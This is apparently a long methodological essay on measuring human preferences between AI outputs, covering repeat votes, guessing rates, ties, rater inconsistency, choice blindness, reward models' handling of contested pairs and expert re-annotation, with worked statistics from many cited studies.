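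To test whether A is better liked, Moody discards the 80 raters who switched and applies a binomial test to the 170 who didn't. He doesn't use the figures 57 and 33 because they depend on the assumption that exactly half of the guessers switch. If the panel has no overall preference, the 170 should divide about evenly, no matter how many of them guessed the same way twice. The test statistic is (97 − 73)/√170, or 1.84 (Moody gives 1.83, probably from rounded percentages). That is above the 90% confidence threshold of 1.645 but below the 95% threshold of 1.96. The first vote alone gives (137 − 113)/√250, or 1.52, which is below both.

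Moody likens this to creating a natural "sensory panel" by removing people who can't give consistent preferences. But the two votes of someone who switches cancel each other, so an analyst who keeps all 250 people and averages each person's two votes gets the same statistic of 1.84. The extra sensitivity comes from asking twice and doesn't require excluding anyone. Moody reports that in past studies a sample of 250 with a repeat was on average as sensitive as a sample of 375 without one. Across 119 tests, the method found 13 significant differences that a single vote would have missed. Some of those may be false alarms, since a test at the 90% level flags one in ten comparisons between equally liked products.

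The calculation changes when raters can vote for a tie. Moody counts people who state no preference as non-discriminators, but some raters see a difference and still judge the responses equally good. It is better to estimate how guessers vote from identical pairs. In the earlier example, identical pairs drew 35% A votes, 35% B votes and 30% ties. At those rates, raters who perceive nothing and vote independently each time switch between A and B 24.5% of the time. If 10% of the panel switches on a real pair, the estimated guessing share is 10/24.5, or about 41%. Doubling the 10% would give only 20%.

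Moody's tasters each judged one pair, but AI raters usually judge dozens, and the same rater may guess on a question of tax law and choose firmly between two cover letters. The doubled switching rate therefore estimates the share of judgements in which the rater perceived no difference, rather than the share of raters who guess.

Repeated votes by one rater are also not independent. If someone likes long answers and model A writes long answers, ten repeated votes for A are little more than one piece of evidence. Suppose 50 raters each repeat ten pairs, and results within a rater have a correlation of 0.1. The 500 repeats then carry as much information as 500/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 263, independent ones. Analysts should therefore compute margins of error by resampling whole raters. They should also be slow to label individual raters, because a rater whose true switching rate is 32% will often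 switch on as few as two or as many as five of ten pairs.

### Two panels with the same switching rate

The doubling rule assumes that every rater either has a fixed preference or guesses. But many raters probably like one response somewhat better and choose it most of the time.

Suppose a second oatmeal panel has 250 members and no guessers. 145 members lean to recipe A and 105 to recipe B, and each person chooses their favoured recipe 80% of the time. A person can switch in either order, favourite first or favourite second, so the expected switching rate is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, which is 80 people. The expected number who choose A twice is 145 × 0.64 + 105 × 0.04, or 97, and the expected number who choose B twice is 73. These figures match Moody's, so the doubling rule would wrongly give an estimate of 160 guessers.

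A third vote from each rater doesn't help. If a rater chooses A with probability p, their three votes are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), and they switch between two votes with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of unanimous triples is therefore always 1 − 1.5s, where s is the overall switching rate, whatever the mixture of raters. A fourth vote does add new information, but only a little.

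| | 160 guessers and 90 with a fixed preference | 250 who choose their favourite 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A twice | 97 | 97 |
| Chose B twice | 73 | 73 |
| Switched | 80 | 80 |
| Unanimous over three votes | 52% | 52% |
| Unanimous over four votes | 44% | 41% |
| Unanimous over six votes | 38% | 26% |

An evaluator would need about 2,300 raters, each judging the same pair four times, to distinguish 44% from 41% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. About 120 raters would be enough if each judged the pair six times, but few people can do that without remembering it.

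The doubled rate is still useful as an upper limit. Pure guessers who vote independently each time switch half the time, so their share cannot exceed 2s. In both panels, then, at most 64% of people perceive no difference. The limit fails if raters switch less because they remember their earlier votes. Raters who switch to balance out their earlier votes, as in Moody's example, push the estimate further above the true share of guessers, so the limit still holds but is less informative.

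It often matters which panel the evaluator has. If 64% of raters see no difference and the rest have firm preferences, that minority may have noticed something the others missed, and the evaluator should ask them what it was. If every rater has a mild preference, there may be no such group to question. Asking how strong each preference is helps tell the two panels apart, because raters with firm preferences should mark "much better" and those with mild ones "slightly better".

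### Inconsistent raters and differing raters

Repeat pairs also let the analyst split the variation in votes into each rater's own inconsistency and the stable differences between raters, which remain even after everyone has voted many times.

Let p be a rater's probability of choosing A, and let P be the average of p over the panel. The variance of a single vote by a randomly chosen rater is P(1 − P). It equals the average of p(1 − p), which measures inconsistency within raters, plus the variance of p between raters. The within-rater part is half the switching rate, so asking the same raters again measures it, and subtracting it from P(1 − P) gives the between-rater part. When P is 0.5, the total variance is 0.25. All of it is within raters if everyone guesses, and all of it is between raters if half the panel always chooses A and the other half always chooses B.

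For the oatmeal test, P is 0.548 and the total variance is 0.248. Of that, 0.16 is within raters and 0.088 is between them. So about 65% of the variation is inconsistency, and 35% is stable disagreement about which recipe is better. These shares are the same in both panels of the table. The split makes no assumption about who guesses, so it still holds when the doubling rule fails.

If instead every rater chooses A 80% of the time, the switching rate is again 32%, but the vote total is about 200 to 50. The total variance and the within-rater variance are both 0.16, so none of the variance comes from stable differences between raters. The raters share one preference but express it unreliably. The switching rate therefore has to be interpreted together with the vote total.

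Comparing how often different raters agree with how often one rater repeats a choice gives the same information. In the oatmeal test, two different tasters choose the same recipe 50.5% of the time, barely above chance, while one taster repeats their own earlier choice 68% of the time. The gap of 17.5 points is twice the variance between raters. If there were no gap, the tasters would have no stable disagreement.

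Studies of language data usually report only how well different annotators agree with each other. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found in a systematic review that natural language processing researchers rarely measure whether annotators agree with themselves over time. It argues that researchers should, partly because this could help explain why annotators disagree.

### Repeat votes on AI outputs

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct test–retest evidence on chatbot answers. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history. For each question, they compared an answer that used stored facts about them with one that didn't, using a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten participants returned after three days to judge 75 comparisons again.

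The raters chose the same side in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so for 34 of the 46 preferences they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had first marked "slightly better" (58.6%). The sample is small, and even if all the judgements were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from 57% to 79% overall and from 41% to 77% for the slight preferences. Strong preferences were repeated more often than slight ones, as expected, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

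The overall figure happens to equal the one for Moody's oatmeal, but a guessing share of 64% would be too high here because raters who chose a side the first time could answer "about the same" the second time, which the study counts as a failure to repeat. Participants chose "about the same" in 18% of all judgements. If guessers do so at that rate and otherwise pick a side at random, they repeat their side 41% of the time. With 32% failing to repeat, at most about 54% of the judgements were then guesses.

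For each participant in the study, an LLM screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 in which the use of memory had changed the answer most. Votes on two strong answers that differ less would probably be less stable.

Because raters repeated their slight preferences so unreliably, the study's main experiments use only the 291 of 821 judgements that called one output "much better". That may be sensible for training a model on clear examples, but it discards the votes that are most interesting for explaining ties, and 29 repeated comparisons are a weak basis for discarding them.

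Qiu and colleagues found more consistent judgements of similarity. Their annotators gave the same rating the second time in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Ratings changed by an average of a third of a point or less on the five-point scale. People may judge similarity more consistently than quality because their similarity ratings depend less on priorities that can change. With 24 repeats per question, the comparison is only suggestive.

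### What happens when evaluators remove inconsistent raters

Evaluators may want to drop raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how this affects the results in two datasets that use 100-point scales. People score AI responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers looked for pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

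In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who hold no opinion, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. The 44 cases were selected for large disagreement, so these figures describe how raters contradict themselves, not how often.

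The PluriHarms rate of 35.7% needs more caution because participants never scored the same prompt twice. The researchers instead matched prompts that were similar in meaning. They classified 392 of the 673 matched observations as involving prompts that differ in harmfulness, which a careful rater should score differently. Among the 281 observations on equivalent prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

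Raters who were more consistent than the median scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is a systematic bias towards leniency, not random noise around a shared opinion.

Part of that link may come from how people use the scale. Someone who scores nearly every prompt at 95 has little room to contradict himself by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has plenty. If so, removing "inconsistent" raters would remove people with moderate opinions. The researchers say it is still unknown whether this filtering improves models trained on the votes.

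For pairwise votes, it is safer to let a rater's switched votes on a pair cancel, as in Moody's test, and keep their other votes, because a rater who guesses on one close pair may catch an error on the next. Excluding a rater entirely makes sense if they also contradict themselves on pairs with an obvious winner.

### Raters who don't notice that their choice has changed

A vote can be unstable even within seconds. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted an experiment on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. For four pairs per person, that page showed the answer the worker had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Workers objected in only 18 of the 200 trials, so 91.0% of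 the swaps went unnoticed (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%).

In one trial, a worker chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the worker praised this answer as "specific and accurate".

The 91% includes workers who had a preference, so it isn't the share who guessed. Wu sorted the written reasons by which answer they fitted, using language models as coders and checking the results by hand. In 34.5% of the trials, the worker didn't report a swap but gave a reason that matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they had a preference and remembered something about it. In 21.0% the reason matched the answer swapped in, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). The page also showed only one answer, with no label, so workers had nothing to compare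 it with. A worker who suspected a fault in the website might have said nothing.

The experiment is still relevant to repeat pairs. Reasons that raters write after voting are weak evidence that the vote had a basis, because people can justify a choice they never made. Asking for reasons between the two votes may also alter the second one. Wu cites earlier work in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices. Evaluators should therefore collect both votes before asking for explanations, and should never show raters their first vote. Wu leaves repeated votes on unaltered pairs to future work, so the experiment doesn't measure how many workers would have chosen the same answer again.

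### When raters tie on the same pairs

Repeated ratings show how consistent each rater is, and a related test compares the ties of different raters. If two raters each call 30% of pairs a tie, and their ties have nothing to do with the responses, they will both call a tie on only about 9% of pairs. If they both call a tie on 25%, the cause must be something about the pairs rather than the raters' moods or habits.

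Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, collected judgements of this kind on mathematical solutions written by language models. Three of the paper's authors and one outside annotator with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared solutions for conciseness, ease of computation, simplicity of ideas, insight and elegance. For each quality, two people judged the same 62 pairs of solutions. Agreement on a pair was scored as 100% if they gave the same verdict, 50% if one called a tie and the other had a preference, and 0% if they had opposite preferences. Overall agreement was between 80.7% and 85.1% for four of the qualities but 58.2% for conciseness.

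Two raters who guess score 50% on this measure, and a little more if they often tie. The annotators therefore agreed about conciseness hardly more often than if they had guessed. They explained that solutions were wordy in several places and that each of them had noticed different ones.

In one example, two solutions to a problem about an 11-sided polygon follow the same steps to the same quadratic equation, but one takes 987 words and the other 491. Both annotators called the longer one more verbose and independently recorded ties on the other four qualities, evidently because the argument is the same. Petrov and colleagues conclude that annotators who both record a tie mostly do so because the solutions are close, not because they are undecided. Their examples fit this conclusion, but they chose them by hand, so the examples don't show how often ties coincide across the whole sample.

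*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) has a clearer count. Three annotators each labelled the same 100 comparisons with one of four verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. Each annotator used the two tie labels for 41% to 53% of the items. All three gave the same label to 70 items, compared with about six expected if they had chosen labels at random. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.71. With ties this frequent and agreement this high, most of the ties must reflect something in the items. The paper infers that the task is "objectively decidable", which is a fair conclusion about consistency under its instructions.

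Agreement figures can mislead if they don't count a tie against a preference as disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators compared research ideas from different AI systems. They gave opposite preferences in only 10% of cases, but exactly the same verdict in only 44.0%, with an interval from 30% to 58%. In the remaining 46%, one person called a tie where the other had a preference. Two people who never read the ideas, and who each vote tie 55% of the time and split their other votes evenly, would contradict each other in 10% of cases and match exactly in 40%. The study's figures are therefore compatible with almost no shared perception, and don't show that the annotators basically agree and differ only in how readily they call a tie. An evaluator needs each rater's tie rate to interpret these figures.

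Even strong agreement on ties doesn't show that the responses are equal. In one of the proof comparisons, both annotators recorded a tie, but the language model judge picked a winner. Petrov and colleagues suggest that people may have more trouble than an automated system making fine distinctions between similar solutions. The judge may equally have picked a winner without evidence, as Yagubyan's judges did. The annotators' agreement doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because it would be the same in either case.

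Raters can also make the same mistake each time they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency while answering a different question from the one the evaluator asked. Missing knowledge has the same effect. Two raters who don't know number theory could each choose the irrelevant Sieve of Eratosthenes answer twice, so their switching rate would be zero and their agreement perfect.

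## Testing whether a split is a matter of taste

Repeat pairs can show that half of a panel reliably prefers response A and the other half reliably prefers B, but they can't show why. The two halves may have different tastes, one half may keep missing an error, or the prompt may leave out something that raters fill in differently. The split isn't necessarily a matter of taste just because nobody has pointed out a mistake, so it is better to look for results that taste would produce and a missed error usually would not. The table lists four such results, along with other things that could cause them.

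| Result that suggests taste | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Raters on both sides name the same difference but value it in opposite ways | Raters make up reasons after voting |
| A rater's other votes, or the group they belong to, predict their side | The groups differ in knowledge rather than taste |
| The split closes when the prompt states what the user wants | Raters work through a checklist and stop looking for other faults |
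| The split persists among raters known to catch errors | The response contains a kind of error that these raters miss |

### Do both sides name the same difference?

In the necklace example, both sides would name length as the difference and disagree only about whether it is good. If B's supporters instead say that A contains a false claim, and A's supporters never mention it, the split may not be a matter of taste. The evaluator can check the claim and ask A's supporters whether they noticed it.

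Wu's raters defended choices they had never made, so evaluators should ask raters how the two outputs differ separately from why the difference matters. A statement such as "A is longer" is more useful than a reason because the evaluator can check it against the text.

Reading behaviour may also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs preference votes with estimates of which words the rater looked at. One rater compared two replies to a request for interesting ways to flavour beef patties. The rater dwelt on one reply's odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and chose that reply over one that suggested a teriyaki marinade. Such records could show that a rater skipped a passage containing an error, but not whether a rater who read the passage recognised the error.

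In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test on experts. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a shared rating scale. Each then read the same 360 responses by four language models to prompts about mental health, and scored them from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

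The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what a chatbot can do. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4 on this quality, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C reported giving high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They disagreed about what a chatbot should disclose, so pointing out the missing reminder to A would not have settled the disagreement.

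The study still doesn't show that the psychiatrists would split consistently when comparing pairs. Each psychiatrist scored each response once, so nobody knows how often they would repeat their scores. Differences in strictness also matter less when people compare two responses. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, so C would have scored both responses 2 in about 85% of randomly drawn pairs. When A and C disagreed about a pair on this quality, usually one would prefer a response and the other would vote for a tie, rather than the two picking opposite winners.

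### Do a rater's other votes predict the choice?

A rater's taste stays much the same from one pair to the next. Someone who chooses the longer answer about necklaces because they like detail should also tend to choose longer answers about cooking or physics. An evaluator can test for this by predicting each rater's vote on a pair from that rater's votes on other pairs, and counting how often the prediction is right.

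Suppose 40 raters each judge 20 pairs in which one response is much longer, and the longer response wins half of all votes. If no rater prefers longer or shorter responses, the number of times each rater picks the longer one varies like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, with a variance of 5. If half the raters pick the longer response 60% of the time and the rest pick it 40% of the time, the variance is 8.8. A test at the 5% level would detect that modest difference in taste about 80% of the time.

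Testing whether a split is a matter of taste requires knowing who cast each vote. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares. Suppose raters split 50–50 between a long and a short response on each of two pairs. If the same people chose the long response both times, that suggests a taste for length. But the totals would be the same if everyone who chose the long response on one pair chose the short one on the other.

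Evaluators can also try to predict votes from a rater's age, country or profession. A split can be a matter of taste even if these traits don't predict it, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, as Halpern and colleagues note. Traits can also predict a split that comes from knowledge. If everyone with a mathematics degree rejects the Sieve of Eratosthenes answer and everyone else accepts it, education predicts the votes perfectly, but the groups differ in what they know. A split suggests taste when votes follow a preference for brevity that raters also show on unrelated subjects, and an undetected difference when votes follow training in the subject of the pair.

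### Does the split close when the prompt says more?

*Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data used to train a preference model. The term includes differing values, lapses of judgement and differing labelling criteria, so it covers both taste and error.

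They prove that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count, in which a response earns credit for each alternative it beats, however narrowly. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1.0. A wins 60% of the votes, although its average value is 0.60 and B's is 0.94. The model learns to prefer A whether the 40% have unusual tastes or have noticed a dangerous error.

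One kind of hidden context, what the user needs, is easy to supply. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Is coffee good for you?", where a good answer depends on the person's health. They had GPT-4o classify 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test language models. It labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, with some prompts in several categories. The researchers then used language models to write follow-up questions, such as whether the user has hypertension, along with answers, and showed both to raters as context.

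They compared three pairs of models on 100 prompts each, with three raters per comparison. Their agreement score is the average share of raters who voted with the majority. Without context, it was between 66.0% and 71.3%, barely better than the roughly 65–69% expected if three raters voted at random and called a tie on 10–20% of pairs. When only the raters saw the context, agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points. When the models saw it too, agreement was 3.0 to 8.7 points higher than without context. Only the 8.7-point gain was statistically significant.

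The relevant gains for a test of taste are the smaller ones, because models that see the context write different responses. These gains are too uncertain to show that missing context caused much of the disagreement. Before voting, raters who saw the context also had to mark which of the stated needs each response met, and this checklist may have raised agreement.

Raters who split can also come to agree on a tie. In one comparison, raters judged responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B had written without context. Once the raters saw the context, the share of majority verdicts that were ties rose from 3.75% to 17.65%. Perhaps both responses met the stated needs, so raters no longer had a reason to choose. But raters who are checking a list of requirements may also overlook an error that isn't on the list.

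A stronger version of the test adds opposite needs to two copies of the same prompt and gives each copy to a different panel. In one MultiPref prompt, someone who had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" asked for an explanation, and raters disagreed over two answers of differing complexity. An evaluator could add "I'm twelve" to one copy and "I study physics" to the other. If complexity caused the split, the first panel should converge on the simpler answer and the second on the more technical one. If both panels choose the same answer, or stay divided, something else is involved.

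### Do raters who catch errors also split?

Suppose 100 raters split 50–50, and 30 of them have shown on other pairs that they catch nine errors in ten. If these 30 also split about evenly, an error of the kind they catch probably didn't cause the overall split. If 27 of them choose A, then only 23 of the other 70 do, and the most careful raters strongly agree even though the full group is evenly divided. With only 30 raters in the subgroup, a 15–15 split is compatible with anything from a third to two thirds of such raters preferring A.

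Raters' professional qualifications are not enough for this test. The three psychiatrists agreed little on correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence (intraclass correlation 0.204). The evidence may be unsettled, or some of them may have missed errors. An evaluator also needs to know how often the raters catch errors in similar material.

### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* examines the text of contested pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues took diverging pairs, in which raters picked opposite winners and at least one rater had a significant preference, from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with each response scored from 1 to 5 by three to five people. There, they counted a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They found that 24% of HelpSteer2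 pairs diverged, and in 15% raters had significant preferences in opposite directions.

The researchers drew up their list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
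|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Underspecified prompt | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
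| Refusals | Safety | Whether safety is a reason to refuse | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | Whether there is a mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

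The four style causes fit the definition of taste best. An underspecified prompt lacks information that the evaluator can supply. Disagreements about refusals mostly reflect values, and they count as taste unless the evaluator has a policy that makes one side wrong. Only the last row is plainly about mistakes, but mistakes can also appear under other headings. The example for capabilities is a garbled sum, "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" One response says the expression can't be evaluated, and the other tries to interpret it. The obvious reading gives 20, so an evaluator could call the first response a failure.

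Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to taste and vague prompts because factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of the cases. But the researchers assigned the causes themselves, and if they missed an error in one of those pairs, they would have seen only the stylistic causes, so the true shares for errors may be higher than 14% and 24%. Verbosity can also plausibly explain almost any split, since almost any two responses differ in length. To check this, the same readers could label contested and agreed pairs without knowing which were which. If they cited verbosity just as often for the agreed pairs, it would explain little of the disagreement.

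### Reward models don't flag contested pairs

Reward models don't necessarily give similar scores to two responses when people are divided about them, though a developer might hope they would. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores put responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 points apart when raters diverged, and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie.

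They then used AUROC to measure how well small gaps between scores identified contested pairs, those with strong preferences on both sides. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen one that raters agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5. Models that give each response a single score, including two large published ones, had AUROCs of only 0.400 to 0.494. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label didn't help.

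Models that predict a range of scores for each response did better, with AUROCs between 0.582 and 0.648 for the versions that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The text of the responses therefore contains some information about whether people will disagree, but not enough to diagnose a single pair. In MultiPref, an LLM judge named a winner about as often on diverging pairs (73.8%) as on pairs where raters agreed (73.1%). Neither a large gap in reward nor a confident verdict from the judge shows that a split comes from error rather than taste.

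### Several correct answers, and paraphrases

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, identify two kinds of subjective case: prompts that allow several correct answers, and pairs of responses that paraphrase each other. They had three annotators sort 25 pairs from each of six datasets. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimate with a reward model's prediction.

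The correlation was 0.572 on the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several correct answers, and 0.802 on the 44 with a single correct answer. Part of this gap may arise because a larger share of the pairs with several correct answers came from datasets that the model had not trained on. On datasets it had trained on, the correlations were 0.691 and 0.835, respectively.

The correlation was almost the same on the 26 paraphrased pairs (0.631) as on the rest (0.640), although the paper's abstract calls it weak both for paraphrases and for questions with several correct answers. When several answers are correct, people may have good reasons to want different ones, whereas a split between paraphrases more likely reflects real parity and guessing, apart from any preference for one wording. The study can't confirm either reading because it relies on three people's guesses about ten others rather than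 actual votes, let alone repeated ones.

### Why experts agree more about law than about arts

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report how agreement varies by subject. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared AI-written research reports, and three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for arts. If each side wins about half of the votes, two raters agree about 75% of the time on law and about 67% of the time on arts.

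Lv and colleagues describe law and science as more verifiable and arts as inherently subjective. The gap in kappa fits that description, but conflicting tastes and guessing both lower kappa, so raters may instead have guessed more often on arts reports.

Checkable facts could explain the higher agreement on law without any difference in taste. If a rater finds that a legal report cites a repealed statute, other raters will accept that as a reason to reject it. Reviewers had already removed reports with obvious factual errors, so only subtler errors could explain the gap this way. Lawyers may also share expectations about what a report should cover, but the annotators rotated across queries, so a legal report may not have gone to a lawyer.

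To find out, an evaluator could show the same raters some law pairs and some arts pairs again. If they repeat their choices equally often in both subjects, the lower agreement on arts reflects stable differences between people. The evaluator could also give raters a verified list of the factual errors in each report. If agreement on arts then rises to the level for law, the raters had disagreed because they lacked facts. If agreement stays low and their choices remain stable, taste is the better explanation.

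### Is disagreement signal or noise?

Researchers who see disagreement between raters as useful information argue that averaging destroys it. If one psychiatrist gives a response 4 for boundaries and another gives it 2, the average is 3, which matches neither view. Recruiting more psychiatrists would make the average more precise but would not make it anyone's judgement. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that evaluators keep the ratings from each approach separate. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also recommends choosing raters who reflect the target population and publishing each rater's votes.

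Zhang and colleagues also found that small gaps in reward did not pick out the contested pairs. This counts against the simplest version of the noise view, in which all raters share one preference and express it with random error, because such raters would disagree most when the responses were nearly equal. The evidence is not decisive, because the contested pairs in that test had significant preferences on both sides, and selecting such pairs favours those with conspicuous differences.

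The best argument that disagreement is noise is that people contradict themselves in repeat votes, and that many supposed preferences may not exist. Without repeat votes, the causes assigned to MultiPref pairs and the psychiatrists' interviews can't show how much of the disagreement would recur. Noise also does harm if developers mistake it for diversity. Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even low levels of random preference noise drastically degrade reward models.

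Larger panels should give different results under the two views. Lv and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and they treat this as a practical upper limit on how well a model can predict the majority vote. That is right if every pair either has a unanimous favourite or divides opinion exactly in half. But if five out of six experts would choose the same report in every pair, two experts would agree 72% of the time, while a model that always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three experts 93% of the time. Adding raters would then reveal a clear favourite in each pair, which it would not do if tastes were evenly divided.

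Raters sometimes disagree about a prediction that could be tested, rather than because of taste or noise. Psychiatrist B worried that a cold response, however safe, would make a person close the chat and not try again. Other psychiatrists could reasonably doubt that. Nobody could check it from the text, but researchers could by following users. An evaluator who attributes the disagreement to clinical philosophy leaves a testable question unanswered.

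### A stable liking for long or confident answers

A real taste can also hide errors, such as a false claim in the longer necklace answer. The tests above may still point to taste, because someone who likes long answers will name length as the difference, and their votes on other pairs will predict their vote on this one. If the prompt asks for a short answer, they may even switch to the shorter one.

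Suppose 100 raters compare two responses, and the longer one contains an error. If nobody noticed the error, half would choose the longer response and half the shorter. One in five raters in each group notices it and rejects the longer response because of it. Ten raters therefore switch to the shorter response, and the result is 40 to 60. An evaluator might report a mild preference for brevity, although 20 raters saw an error that the other 80 missed. Ten of those 20 would have chosen the shorter response anyway, so the evaluator can't tell from their votes that they noticed the error.

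Raters may like a feature for itself or treat it as evidence of quality. One person wants a long answer because they enjoy the detail, while another assumes that a long answer is more thorough. Most people probably value confidence as a sign that the writer knows the subject. A preference based on such a belief can be mistaken. To test for this, the evaluator can show raters a verified correction and let them vote again. Those who change their vote were using length or confidence as evidence. Those who knowingly keep it have a taste, which the evaluator may still decide not to count if the standard is accuracy.

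Raters may also judge by style when they don't know what the user needs. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, the share of written reasons that cited features such as style, tone or length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when judges saw the context.

Another way to separate style from substance is to rewrite both responses to the same length and tone, keep their claims unchanged, and show them to new raters from the same population. If most now vote tie, style probably caused the split. If they converge on one response, style had hidden a difference in content. If they remain divided, they disagree about something other than length or tone. Somebody who knows the subject has to check the rewrites, because an editor who shortens an answer can easily delete an error along with the padding.

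## Re-annotation by experts

The most direct way to look for an undetected difference is to show the same pairs to subject experts. But experts also overlook errors, guess and have their own tastes, so an evaluator can't simply replace the crowd's votes with theirs. The value of an expert's verdict depends on how the evaluator collects it and on the reasons the expert gives.

### Collecting the expert votes

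The sample should include pairs that most raters called a tie, pairs with split votes and pairs with a clear winner. If experts find serious faults that the panel missed, and find them equally often in decided and tied pairs, the panel is unreliable in general and its ties need no special explanation. Mixing the groups also keeps experts from assuming that every pair is close in quality.

Some pairs tied by chance and would probably get a winner if anyone voted on them again. To avoid crediting these new winners to expertise, the evaluator should also give part of the sample to new raters from the original population, with the same time and materials as the experts. If these raters also find the faults, the first panel lacked time or context rather than knowledge, and fixing that is cheaper than hiring experts.

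Experts should not see the earlier votes, the names of the models or each other's notes. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how far experts trust existing marks by asking professional translators to correct lists of errors in translated news articles. The researchers had added false entries to the lists, each marking as a major error one or two words that none of three earlier annotators had faulted. On average, the translators left 12.8% of the false entries unchanged in Chinese–English texts and 24.8% in English–German ones. One translator left 78.8% unchanged.

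In the same experiment, translators who went back over their own lists added new errors equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. Experts therefore miss many errors on a first reading, even when marking errors is their regular work, so a second pass is useful. A sensible order is for each expert to vote and list faults alone, then see the other expert's list and accept or reject each entry. The evaluator should keep the first votes, because only those show how much the experts agree independently.

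Each pair needs at least two experts. Suppose two experts judge 100 tied pairs and name the same winner on 60. If both had guessed on every pair, with the 35/30/35 split from the earlier example of identical pairs, they would have named the same winner on about 24.5% of them. Assuming that experts who perceive a difference always agree on the winner, they perceived a difference in (0.60 − 0.245)/(1 − 0.245), or 47%, of the pairs. With sampling error, the share could be between about 34% and 60%. A lone expert with the same abilities would have named a winner on about 84 of the 100 pairs, and an evaluator could have concluded that nearly all the pairs had an undetected difference.

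Experts also need the whole conversation or document, a search engine, a way to run code, and enough time, all of which the first raters lacked. If two experts each judge 300 pairs at four minutes per pair, they need 40 hours in total.

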